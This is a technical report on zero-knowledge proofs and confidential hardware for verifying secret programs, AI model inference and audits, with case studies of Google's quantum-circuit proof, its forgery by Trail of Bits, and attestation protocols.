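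Proofs about programs took longer. The proof for a function that removes duplicates from a list took 25 minutes, and the proof for a sorting function took 49. Each zero-knowledge proof was only 240 bytes long, and any number of customers can check it.

Before the first proof, somebody has to generate public keys for a circuit of the right size. For the sorting function, this took about five and a half hours. Whoever generates the keys could keep the secret random numbers used to make them and use those numbers to forge proofs, so the supplier should not generate the keys alone.

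Some information also leaks to the verifier, who sees upper bounds on the size of the proof and the definitions of the inductive types it uses. Inductive types are data types, such as lists, that are built up from simpler cases. This does no harm if the proof uses only standard types, but if the supplier had defined a type for the library's internal message queue, customers would see how the queue works. The axioms are public too, and customers need to read them to see what the proof assumes. In their examples, Laufer and colleagues assumed some basic facts about numbers instead of proving them.

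### Running a complete checker

These three systems date from before 2025. Since then, general-purpose zkVMs have become fast enough to run an unsimplified Lean checker, though only on small proofs so far. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from MIT, compares this approach with a purpose-built one. microLean has its own small proof language and a checker written in Lurk, a programming language for zero-knowledge proofs. macroLean runs the independent Lean kernel nanoda inside a zkVM called SP1.

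Nanoda needed only minor changes, such as removing the code that prints messages and runs several checks at once. The customer receives a hash that identifies the checker, a hash of the theorem and another of the complete input, so the supplier cannot substitute a dishonest checker or claim to have proved something else. These are the results for the theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers:

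| Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | – | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| microLean | 67 seconds | 576 milliseconds | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean without zero knowledge | 120 seconds | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean with zero knowledge | 957 seconds | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

Most of macroLean's 16 minutes go into a final step that hides the formal proof and shrinks the result to 4 KB. This step takes about the same time for every theorem, so for large enough theorems, running the checker would take longer. MicroLean was faster on this example, but it supports only a small part of Lean's logic and ran out of memory on a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

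The main advantage of macroLean is that nobody has to rewrite the checker as a circuit, but any bugs in the checker remain. Wang and colleagues used a version of nanoda from September 2025, which predates the fixes for the soundness bugs of 2026. A customer with an ordinary exported proof could run it through a corrected kernel, but a customer with a zero-knowledge proof has to ask the supplier for a new one.

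Research now also covers other kinds of verification, such as model checking, which automatically checks how a system behaves over time (*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, 2026).

### Proving what an AI model computed

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a provider used a particular AI model to answer a request. The relation needs no formal proof, because the secret is the weights:

```
public:   commitment C, input x, output y
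secret:   weights W, random number r
prove:    commit(W, r) = C
          running the network with weights W on input x gives y
```

A user cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper AI model, or whether an attacker has altered the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this as the motive for proofs of inference, and suggests that they could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs do not show that the reply is correct or safe.

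Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which means adding up very many products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier confirm a large sum without adding up all its terms. For example, the function f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has the four values 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9.

1. The prover claims a total of 9 and sends g(x) = 7x + 1, which is the sum of f(x, 0) and f(x, 1).
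2. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random number for x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 36.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 16y + 10, which is f(5, y).
4. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36. It picks 3 for y and checks that h(3) and f(5, 3) are both 58.

A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false g would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to defend another false total in the next round. Here two rounds are enough to check a sum of four terms, and 20 rounds would be enough for a million. In a real system the last value depends on the weights, and the prover shows that this value agrees with the commitment. Random numbers added to the messages keep the weights hidden.

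Networks also contain functions that are awkward to write as sums and products. The prover looks up each function's values in a public table and proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

The largest complete proofs have grown quickly, but in 2025 researchers still often ran their tests on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system on the same hardware. The specialised system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) took about 22 seconds on a CPU server. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but reports measurements for only some of its components.

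*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reported proofs for AI models with about 32 billion parameters. Solberg also gives figures for Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. The zkLLM figure below comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

| System | AI model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
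|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, on one GPU | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2, 117 million | 599 seconds, on processors | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds, on processors | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24, on one GPU | Yes |

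These systems prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers the single token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Sable covers the entire reply, including any random choices. But it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret AI model's weights. He recommends it for AI models whose weights are already public.

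### The AI model in the proof and the one in use

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but providers normally run AI models in floating point, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with an integer version. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original Qwen2.5 at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. For FlashProve, Solberg reports disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. Unless the provider serves the integer version to its customers, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one they use.

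*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a project independent of Anthropic, proposes a way to check replies computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The provider commits to the intermediate results, and the system proves a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation in every reply without failing the check. Reducing that share to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

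The provider also has to commit to the right weights. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zero or have a simple pattern. The AI model looks large but needs little computation, and every proof about it is valid. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file and check that it matches Sable's. If they are secret, an auditor has to confirm that the commitment matches the weights that passed the clinical trial or safety test.

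### Scores, training and whole pipelines

A provider can prove a benchmark score without revealing the weights by running the network on each question and adding up the results inside the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does something similar with a measure of how well an AI model predicts text. An auditor chooses the passages, and the system proves that the committed weights reach the claimed value. For one passage of 512 tokens, the operations the system covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the larger model's speed, 1,000 such passages would take about 36 hours.

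The auditor should choose the questions after the provider commits to the weights. Otherwise the provider could train the AI model on the questions first. A provider could also test 20 versions and prove only the best score, so the auditor should ask for a commitment to one version before any testing starts.

Proofs about training take more computation because training has many steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties each step to a record of the data and to a policy on its use. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step when the training changes only a small set of added weights. At the lower figure, 10,000 steps would take almost two days.

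Balan and colleagues want to connect such proofs into a pipeline. Separate proofs would cover the original data, its preparation, training, evaluation, the AI model's replies and the removal of data on request. Each stage would use the commitment from the stage before, so a regulator could trace a model back to its data without seeing either. In 2025 they knew of no complete pipeline. The main difficulty was linking the stages, because researchers had designed the proof systems independently.

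### Costs

Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system to process the same prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model normally, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for an occasional medical dispute, but not for every message to a chatbot. Before either system appeared, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) described this kind of software as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary serving.

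Ordinary processors are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for the large version of GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of text, using 32 processor threads. The size of the witness, which includes every intermediate result in the network, accounts for much of the time and memory required. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a single fine-tuning step for an AI model with 7 billion parameters that needed 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fitted on an 80 GB GPU only because the system processed one layer at a time.

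Large formal proofs still take too long to check in zero knowledge. Even without the final zero-knowledge step, macroLean took about 10,000 times as long as Lean on its simplest theorem. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about six hours to build and check in Lean on 96 cores. At macroLean's rate, it would take the same cores more than six years. Splitting the proof into smaller parts would help, but the supplier would then have to show that the parts belong together.

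Providers can avoid most of the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They could commit to all their replies, then prove a random 1% of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks one random path through the network, with a proof that takes 12 milliseconds to verify. For the same 7-billion-parameter AI model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it. However, the path-checking method reveals the weights along the path and can miss small changes elsewhere.

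### What can still go wrong

The specification has to be public because the customer must read it to judge the theorem. A specification such as "the library never writes outside its memory" reveals little, but one that describes how the library decodes every type of message might reveal the supplier's private message format. The supplier can prove a weaker property instead, but the customer may then learn too little.

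Secrecy also makes some of the usual checks harder. The device company can look for contradictory assumptions in the public specification, but it cannot change the secret program to see whether the proof fails. The supplier would have to make those changes and prove the results separately.

A zero-knowledge proof can make a poor test of an AI model look more impressive than it is. A supplier might prove that its sepsis-detection network recognised 95% of cases in a committed set of patient records. If all the patients came from one hospital, or the labels were wrong, the score would still be true and the proof valid, but neither would show how well the network works elsewhere.

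A bug in the circuit or in the program inside the zkVM is more dangerous, because it can let a prover "prove" something false. Wang and colleagues mention that Trail of Bits did this by exploiting bugs in the software behind one of Google's claims about quantum computing. An expert can't look for the invalid step, as they could in an ordinary formal proof, because a zero-knowledge proof hides its steps.

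Formal verification can reduce this risk. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes ArkLib, a Lean library that formalises widely used proof protocols, including sumcheck. *SoK* refers to separate projects that verify circuits in Lean. For FlashProve, Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, complete and zero knowledge, but only tested the C++ and GPU code that implements it. A customer should ask which of the protocol, the circuit and the code have been formally verified, and whether outsiders have tried to break the parts that have not.

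### When to use it

A zero-knowledge proof is a good choice if the customer can read the exact public statement, finds it sufficient, and can match the commitment or hash in it to the thing it will use. The supplier must also be able to afford a new proof whenever that thing changes. Even then, an auditor or protected hardware is usually cheaper, so the method is worthwhile mainly when the parties cannot agree on an auditor or chip maker to trust.

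For the whole message library, an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement is the better option today. A zero-knowledge proof would suit a supplier that sells one small, rarely changed component, such as the length check in `fits`, to competing companies that would never accept the same auditor. The supplier could make the proof once, and every customer could check that same proof, which is only a few kilobytes.

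## A worked case of a hidden result: Google's quantum circuits

On March 31, 2026, Google Quantum AI published a zero-knowledge proof about two quantum circuits that it considered too dangerous to release. The circuits would help a future quantum computer break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems. Seventeen days later, a security firm announced a false proof that Google's software had accepted. By early June, a researcher in France had published comparable circuits.

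### What the circuits do

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve called secp256k1, with the equation y² = x³ + 7 and all arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime number. This is the rule for adding two different points, (x1, y1) and (x2, y2):

```
s  = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)
x3 = s*s - x1 - x2
y3 = s*(x1 - x3) - y1
```

A user's private key is a number k, and the public key is a fixed point added to itself k times. An ordinary computer would need about 2^128 steps to work out k from the public key. A large quantum computer could do it quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Most of the algorithm's computation is adding points. No such computer exists yet, but replacing cryptography takes years, so organisations want to know how large the machine would have to be.

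The numbers of qubits and Toffoli gates matter most. Qubits are the quantum computer's memory. A Toffoli gate is an operation on three qubits that flips the third if the first two are both 1. These gates are slow on real hardware, so their number is a rough measure of running time.

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that about a year earlier he had found a much more efficient way to add points. He intended to publish it, as he had with similar results, but others objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

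### What Google proved

Babbush, Zalcman, Gidney and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe one circuit that uses few qubits and another that uses few gates. The proof for each has this form:

```
public:   hash H; limits on operations, qubits and Toffoli gates
secret:   circuit C
prove:    the SHA-256 hash of C is H
          C adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs
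          C stays within the limits
```

To make the proofs, Google wrote a simulator in Rust and ran it inside the zkVM SP1. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but these two use a restricted set of operations that a program can simulate one input at a time. The low-qubit circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the low-gate circuit needs at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Each uses at most 17 million operations in total.

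These figures are for one point addition. The whole attack needs 28, and the table lookups for each add another 196,608 Toffoli gates. For the low-qubit circuit, this comes to 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million. Google's published estimate is fewer than 90 million Toffoli gates and 1,200 qubits. For the low-gate circuit, the same calculation gives 64 million, and the published estimate is fewer than 70 million gates and 1,450 qubits. The zero-knowledge proof does not cover this calculation, but it is standard and anybody can repeat it.

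Google's best-known figures go further beyond what it proved. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes. The earlier qubit counts are for logical qubits, each built from hundreds of physical ones to correct errors. The estimate assumes a particular error rate and control speed, and that the machine has done half the computation before it receives the public key. A recipient who cited the zero-knowledge proof as evidence for the nine-minute figure would be claiming more than Google proved.

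### Correct on 9,024 inputs

The proof shows that the circuit passed a test, not that it is correct for every pair of points. A test is enough because Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong additions. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 independent tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130.

This reasoning fails if the prover can choose the test inputs. The simulator therefore derives them from the circuit's bytes, so the prover has to fix the circuit before learning the inputs. However, a prover can add operations that cancel out, such as flipping a qubit twice, and get new inputs for what is effectively the same circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest that used the same kind of test, in which participants searched for versions that happened to pass.

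Such a search could not get a circuit with a 1% error rate through the test, but with a rate of 0.1%, about one version in 8,300 would pass. Long and colleagues adapted the contest's best circuit from July for use in the full attack. The adapted version failed on 0.19% of 100,000 random inputs, although the original had passed its official test without an error. A recipient should therefore read Google's result as "at least 99% correct", despite the perfect score. Even if each of the 28 additions had a 1% error rate, the total error would be at most 28%, and an attacker could run the algorithm again.

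### A forged proof with no Toffoli gates

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the firm made Google's original verifier accept a false claim. The firm gave Google's simulator a rigged circuit as the secret input and exploited two flaws, without breaking SP1 or the cryptography.

First, the simulator did not validate that input. Every operation in a circuit has a number from 0 to 17 for its type. The simulator used this number twice, once to decide whether to count a Toffoli gate and once to carry out the operation. If the number was outside the permitted range, the compiled program could carry out a Toffoli gate without adding it to the total.

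Second, the simulator did not check that the three qubits in a Toffoli gate were different:

```
c = c XOR (a AND b)     (ordinary Toffoli gate)
c = c XOR (c AND c)     (the same qubit three times: always 0)
```

The second line erases whatever was in the qubit. No quantum gate can do this, because quantum gates must be reversible and the earlier value can't be recovered from the 0. Real circuits need extra qubits and gates to clear their working memory reversibly. Trail of Bits could just erase it, and built the point addition from ordinary computer logic. Its first version used 1,288 qubits, more than Google's low-qubit circuit, so the firm also had to find a more compact method of division.

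| Upper limit in the proof | Google, low-gate | Google, low-qubit | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The forged circuit really contains 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could run it. A claimed total of zero would make any specialist suspicious, but the firm could have chosen any limit, such as two million, which would have looked like a modest improvement on Google's result.

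Google patched the simulator and published new proofs for the same two circuits, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The patch also changed the verification key, a value that identifies the program SP1 ran. The forged proof still passes under the old key, so recipients have to stop accepting that key. The circuits' published hashes also changed, because Google began hashing the original files instead of the simulator's version of them. A reader comparing the two versions of the paper without reading the explanation might have concluded that Google had replaced its circuits.

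### When the proof system is at fault

In Google's case, SP1 worked as intended and correctly proved that a faulty program had accepted the circuit. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes a more general flaw in SP1 itself, found in an earlier version, 3.4.0. A dishonest prover could stop a program before it recorded its output, insert a different output and mark the unfinished run as complete, because one part of the verifier did not check that the program had reached its end.

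LambdaClass and its partners used the flaw to "prove" that 42 is a prime number. They also forged a proof that they knew the private key for the address that received the first bitcoins. Both programs were correct and unaltered, so even the most careful review of their code would not have revealed the problem. Succinct, which develops SP1, reports in *SP1 Security Update* that it fixed the flaw in the next major version and that the final proofs normally used on blockchains already included the missing check. Audits do not always catch such errors. GitLab's *GHSA-c873-wfhp-wx5m* (2025) describes a different missing check in SP1, in code that auditors had examined twice.

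The two kinds of error call for different responses because a flaw in Google's simulator casts doubt only on proofs that use it, whereas a flaw in SP1 can affect proofs about any program. A second zkVM may share SP1's flaw, just as a second proof checker may share a flaw with the first. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that researchers found the same mistake in six zkVMs in March 2026.

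Google's proof also depends on cryptography that Google, in its own paper, expects to fail. SP1's usual proofs do not hide the secret input, so Google converted its proof to a format called Groth16, which does. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge proofs in that format.

### Two months of secrecy

Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published two circuits, with code, that use about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days from Google's announcement.

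Schrottenloher had worked from Google's earlier papers. The part of point addition that takes the most computation is the division, which normally uses Euclid's algorithm, a long series of subtractions and halvings. The circuit saves memory by running the algorithm once to record which steps it takes, then replaying the record to compute the answer. Google's researchers had published the underlying multiplication technique in a paper on another subject. Gidney writes that the researchers knew anyone could uncover the circuits by combining their papers, and did not expect the circuits to stay secret through the year.

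Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs, but to save time he did not simulate every gate. Trail of Bits then built complete versions and ran them through Google's simulator, this time without cheating. *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* includes a circuit that uses fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than either of Google's. More than 100 contest participants and their AI agents went further by improving one another's work.

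| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2.7 | No |
| Google, low-gate | 1,425 | 2.1 | No |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Trail of Bits, best combination | 1,169 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Contest, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 | Yes |

The comparison is approximate because the circuits handle their inputs differently and have different error rates. Still, it is better evidence for Google's claim than the zero-knowledge proof was, because anyone can now inspect circuits that need about the same resources. Google has not published its exact circuits, but keeping them secret no longer protects much.

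One case cannot show how long other secrets would last, and this one was unusually vulnerable because the main idea was already in print. But Gidney also gives reasons why the announcement helped others find the result sooner. Refusing to share a solution attracts people to the problem, and the contest was a direct result of Google's paper. People who know that a solution exists also don't have to wonder whether to keep looking.

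### Was it a good way to disclose?

Google's argument starts from the usual practice for software vulnerabilities, in which the finder tells the affected company and delays publication until there is a fix. Replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes far longer than fixing one program, so Babbush and colleagues consider a long delay justified. They also think that hiding the estimates of the computing resources an attack needs would be dangerous, because people who overestimate those resources will put off preparing. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that an unsupported estimate could itself harm a cryptocurrency by frightening its users. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to offer a way to support the estimates without publishing instructions for an attack.

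Trail of Bits replies that a proof is no substitute for eventual publication, which lets defenders study the details and other researchers build on them. It also argues that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust. The recipient trusts a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the cryptographers who designed it, instead of experts in quantum computing.

The forged proof supports this, since the decisive flaws were in ordinary Rust code and had nothing to do with quantum physics. But one advantage is that outsiders can test the things they now have to trust. If Google had only announced its figures, outsiders would have had nothing to test. Because it also published the simulator and clear instructions, Trail of Bits found the flaws within weeks.

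Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He is probably right about a result that many capable people are trying to reproduce, since Google gained two months of secrecy and had to defend a complicated piece of software. The argument is weaker for something like the supplier's message library, because few outsiders would spend months trying to reconstruct it.

The question soon came up again when US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but their statement left the public to take that assessment on trust.

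### What a recipient should have asked for

A cryptocurrency exchange that read Google's announcement in March 2026 might have used it to decide how quickly to replace its cryptography. Before relying on the proof, it should have asked for the following:

1. A list of the steps between the proved statement and the headline, including the hardware assumptions.
2. The simulator's source code, with instructions for rebuilding it and obtaining the same verification key. Otherwise the exchange could not tell which program the key identified.
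3. The results of hostile tests by somebody outside Google. Giving the simulator an unknown type of operation, or a Toffoli gate with a repeated qubit, would have exposed the flaws in minutes.
4. The version of SP1 and its known flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes another soundness flaw, in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, which became public the day after Trail of Bits announced its forgery.
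5. The error rate that the sample rules out, and the number of versions of the circuit that Google tried.
6. A report from an independent specialist who had examined the circuits in confidence. A reviewer would have noticed a gate that erases a qubit, which the simulator accepted.
7. A date for publishing the circuits or reconsidering the decision to withhold them. Anyone could then check them against the hashes in the proof.

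## Checking inside confidential hardware

A trusted execution environment lets a computer examine the supplier's secret code without the computer's owner being able to see it. An ordinary proof checker can run inside at close to its normal speed, so this approach can handle proofs far too large for zero-knowledge methods. But the parties have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that they also have to trust anyone who can physically open the server.

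### How the protection works

The owner of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Intel's SGX, an early example, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves serve the same purpose using Amazon's own hardware and hypervisor.

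Encryption hides what is inside but does not tell an outsider which software is running there. The system therefore measures each piece of software before starting it, by adding its hash to a chain:

```
m1 = hash(0, firmware)
m2 = hash(m1, operating system)
m3 = hash(m2, program)
```

Changing any of the three pieces changes m3. A malicious program that starts last can add to the chain, but it cannot produce the value that the genuine program would have.

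The hardware then signs a report containing the final measurement, using a secret key that software cannot read. The chip maker issues a certificate stating that this key belongs to one of its chips, and anyone can check the certificate with the maker's public key. The chain of keys ends with the maker's key, so the recipient has to trust the maker that its chips measure software correctly and keep their keys secret.

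### Remote attestation step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's RFC 9334, give names to the roles in this exchange. One of their examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a computer unless it knows the computer is in a good state. Suppose the device company runs a cloud service that analyses readings from its monitors, using the supplier's message library. A hospital could check the service as follows:

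1. The hospital is the Relying Party, because it will act on the result. Its software sends the server a new random number.
2. The server is the Attester. Its processor signs a report, called Evidence, with the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and a public key that the protected program has just created.
3. An auditor's service acts as the Verifier. It follows the certificates back to the chip maker, which is the Endorser.
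4. The Verifier compares the measurement with the Reference Values, which are the measurements of approved releases. The device company supplies these. The Verifier also applies its own rules, for example that the firmware is recent and that debugging is off.
5. The Verifier signs an Attestation Result. If the hospital accepts it, the hospital encrypts its readings with the public key from step 2.

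The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. The hospital can also act as its own Verifier if it has the expertise.

The RFC describes two routes for the messages. In the background-check model, the hospital forwards the Evidence to the Verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the server gets the result first and shows it to every hospital that connects. Reusing the result saves work, but it may be out of date if somebody has since discovered a flaw in the firmware.

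A valid report can still come from a different machine than the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds such reports to the standard protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp, among others. An IETF working group is now using formal verification as it develops standards for attested connections.

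### Running a proof checker on secret code

The supplier and the device company can use the same mechanism to check a proof that the supplier will not release:

1. They agree on a software image containing the proof checkers, the expected theorem and a short program that runs the checkers and outputs the verdict. The image contains no secrets, so both companies can read it, build it and compute its measurement.
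2. A server starts the image in a trusted execution environment. The supplier checks the report, then encrypts its library and exported proof with the public key in the report.
3. The checkers run on the decrypted files. The program outputs "accepted" or "rejected", with the hashes of the theorem and the library.
4. The hardware signs a report that covers this output and the image's measurement. The device company checks the report and compares the library's hash with that of the file it received.

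The supplier reads the image to check that only the verdict and the hashes can leave. The device company reads it to check that the program outputs "accepted" only when the checkers have accepted the right theorem. If the image also builds the proof from source, it needs a sandbox for the supplier's files, because a malicious tactic could otherwise change the verdict.

The slowdown from confidential hardware can be small. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a language model inside and outside a protected environment on the same number of processor cores, and it was about 10% slower inside. If proof checking slowed by the same amount, the six-hour build and check of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about six and a half hours. Finding enough memory for such a large proof might be harder. If someone discovers a bug in a checker, the supplier can rerun the check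 with a corrected image without revealing its code.

### Showing that a server runs the proved binary

A hospital that uses the cloud service may already have a theorem about the library's exact binary. It still needs evidence from remote attestation that the server has loaded that binary.

The measurement usually covers a whole software image, so somebody has to connect it to the library. If the device company publishes the image, an outsider can compute its measurement, extract the library and compare the library's hash with the one in the theorem. The chain of measurements also has to reach the library. In the RFC's example, the permanent start-up code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. If the chain stopped there, the library could change without affecting the report, so the kernel would also have to measure the program.

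Remote attestation and a memory-safety proof complement each other. Like the monitor's start-up hash, the attestation measurement does not detect later changes in memory, which an attacker could make by exploiting a memory-safety bug. The proof rules out such bugs in the library, but not in the rest of the image.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a deployed service that outsiders can check in a similar way. Apple publishes the servers' software images and lists their measurements in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running software in the log. Schnabl and colleagues cite the service as a precedent for letting anyone inspect the software in a protected environment. But Apple also designs the chips, runs the data centres and writes the phone's software, so users depend on one company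 for almost every role in the RFC.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, combined both uses in a design for testing AI models. An AI company does not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to show the company its test questions in advance. The design has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** The company loads its encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment, which makes a quantised version and returns it. A signed report links the hashes of the two versions. The company can skip this step if the original is small enough to test.
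2. **Audit.** The company loads the weights and the auditor loads the test questions and code, each encrypted with a new key from the environment. The tests run in a sandbox and produce one overall score. A public log records a report that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and code.
3. **Use.** The company loads the AI model into another protected environment, which stops if the hash does not match the earlier reports. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back a reply, with a report that ties together the AI model, its audit score, the question and the reply. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator exactly what the audited AI model produced.

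They tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the team quantised the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on ordinary processors. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies).

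| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

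At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU, since ordinary processors outside an enclave already cost 21.7 times as much, which is the figure they use to summarise the cost. The enclave itself roughly doubles the price, mainly because it needs a larger machine. They expect a version with a protected GPU to have an overhead of as little as five times.

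The scores are less precise than they may appear in the signed reports. The same quantised AI model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU because its output is partly random. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The preparation step has a more serious weakness. Schnabl and colleagues would let a company deploy the full AI model based on an audit of the quantised version. The signed report shows that the quantised version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, though some of that gap may come from other differences in the set-up. A recipient should ask for an audit of the version it will use.

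The team also acknowledges that everyone has to trust Amazon, that large AI models do not fit, and that users might be able to copy an AI model by asking it enough questions. The published protocols lack some protections a real service would need, including measures against replaying old messages.

### Confidential GPUs in 2026

Newer hardware has since removed some of these limits. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with its Hopper generation and planned it for Blackwell. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, dates the first such GPU, the H100, to 2023 and Google's announcement of confidential cloud clusters with H100s to May 2025. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still described the lack of support for several GPUs at once as a limit. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation supports encryption across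 an entire rack; the standard Rubin rack has 72 GPUs.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX instead and add trusted I/O, which protects the connection between a virtual machine and devices such as GPUs. Anyone who builds a checking service on SGX now will eventually have to move it.

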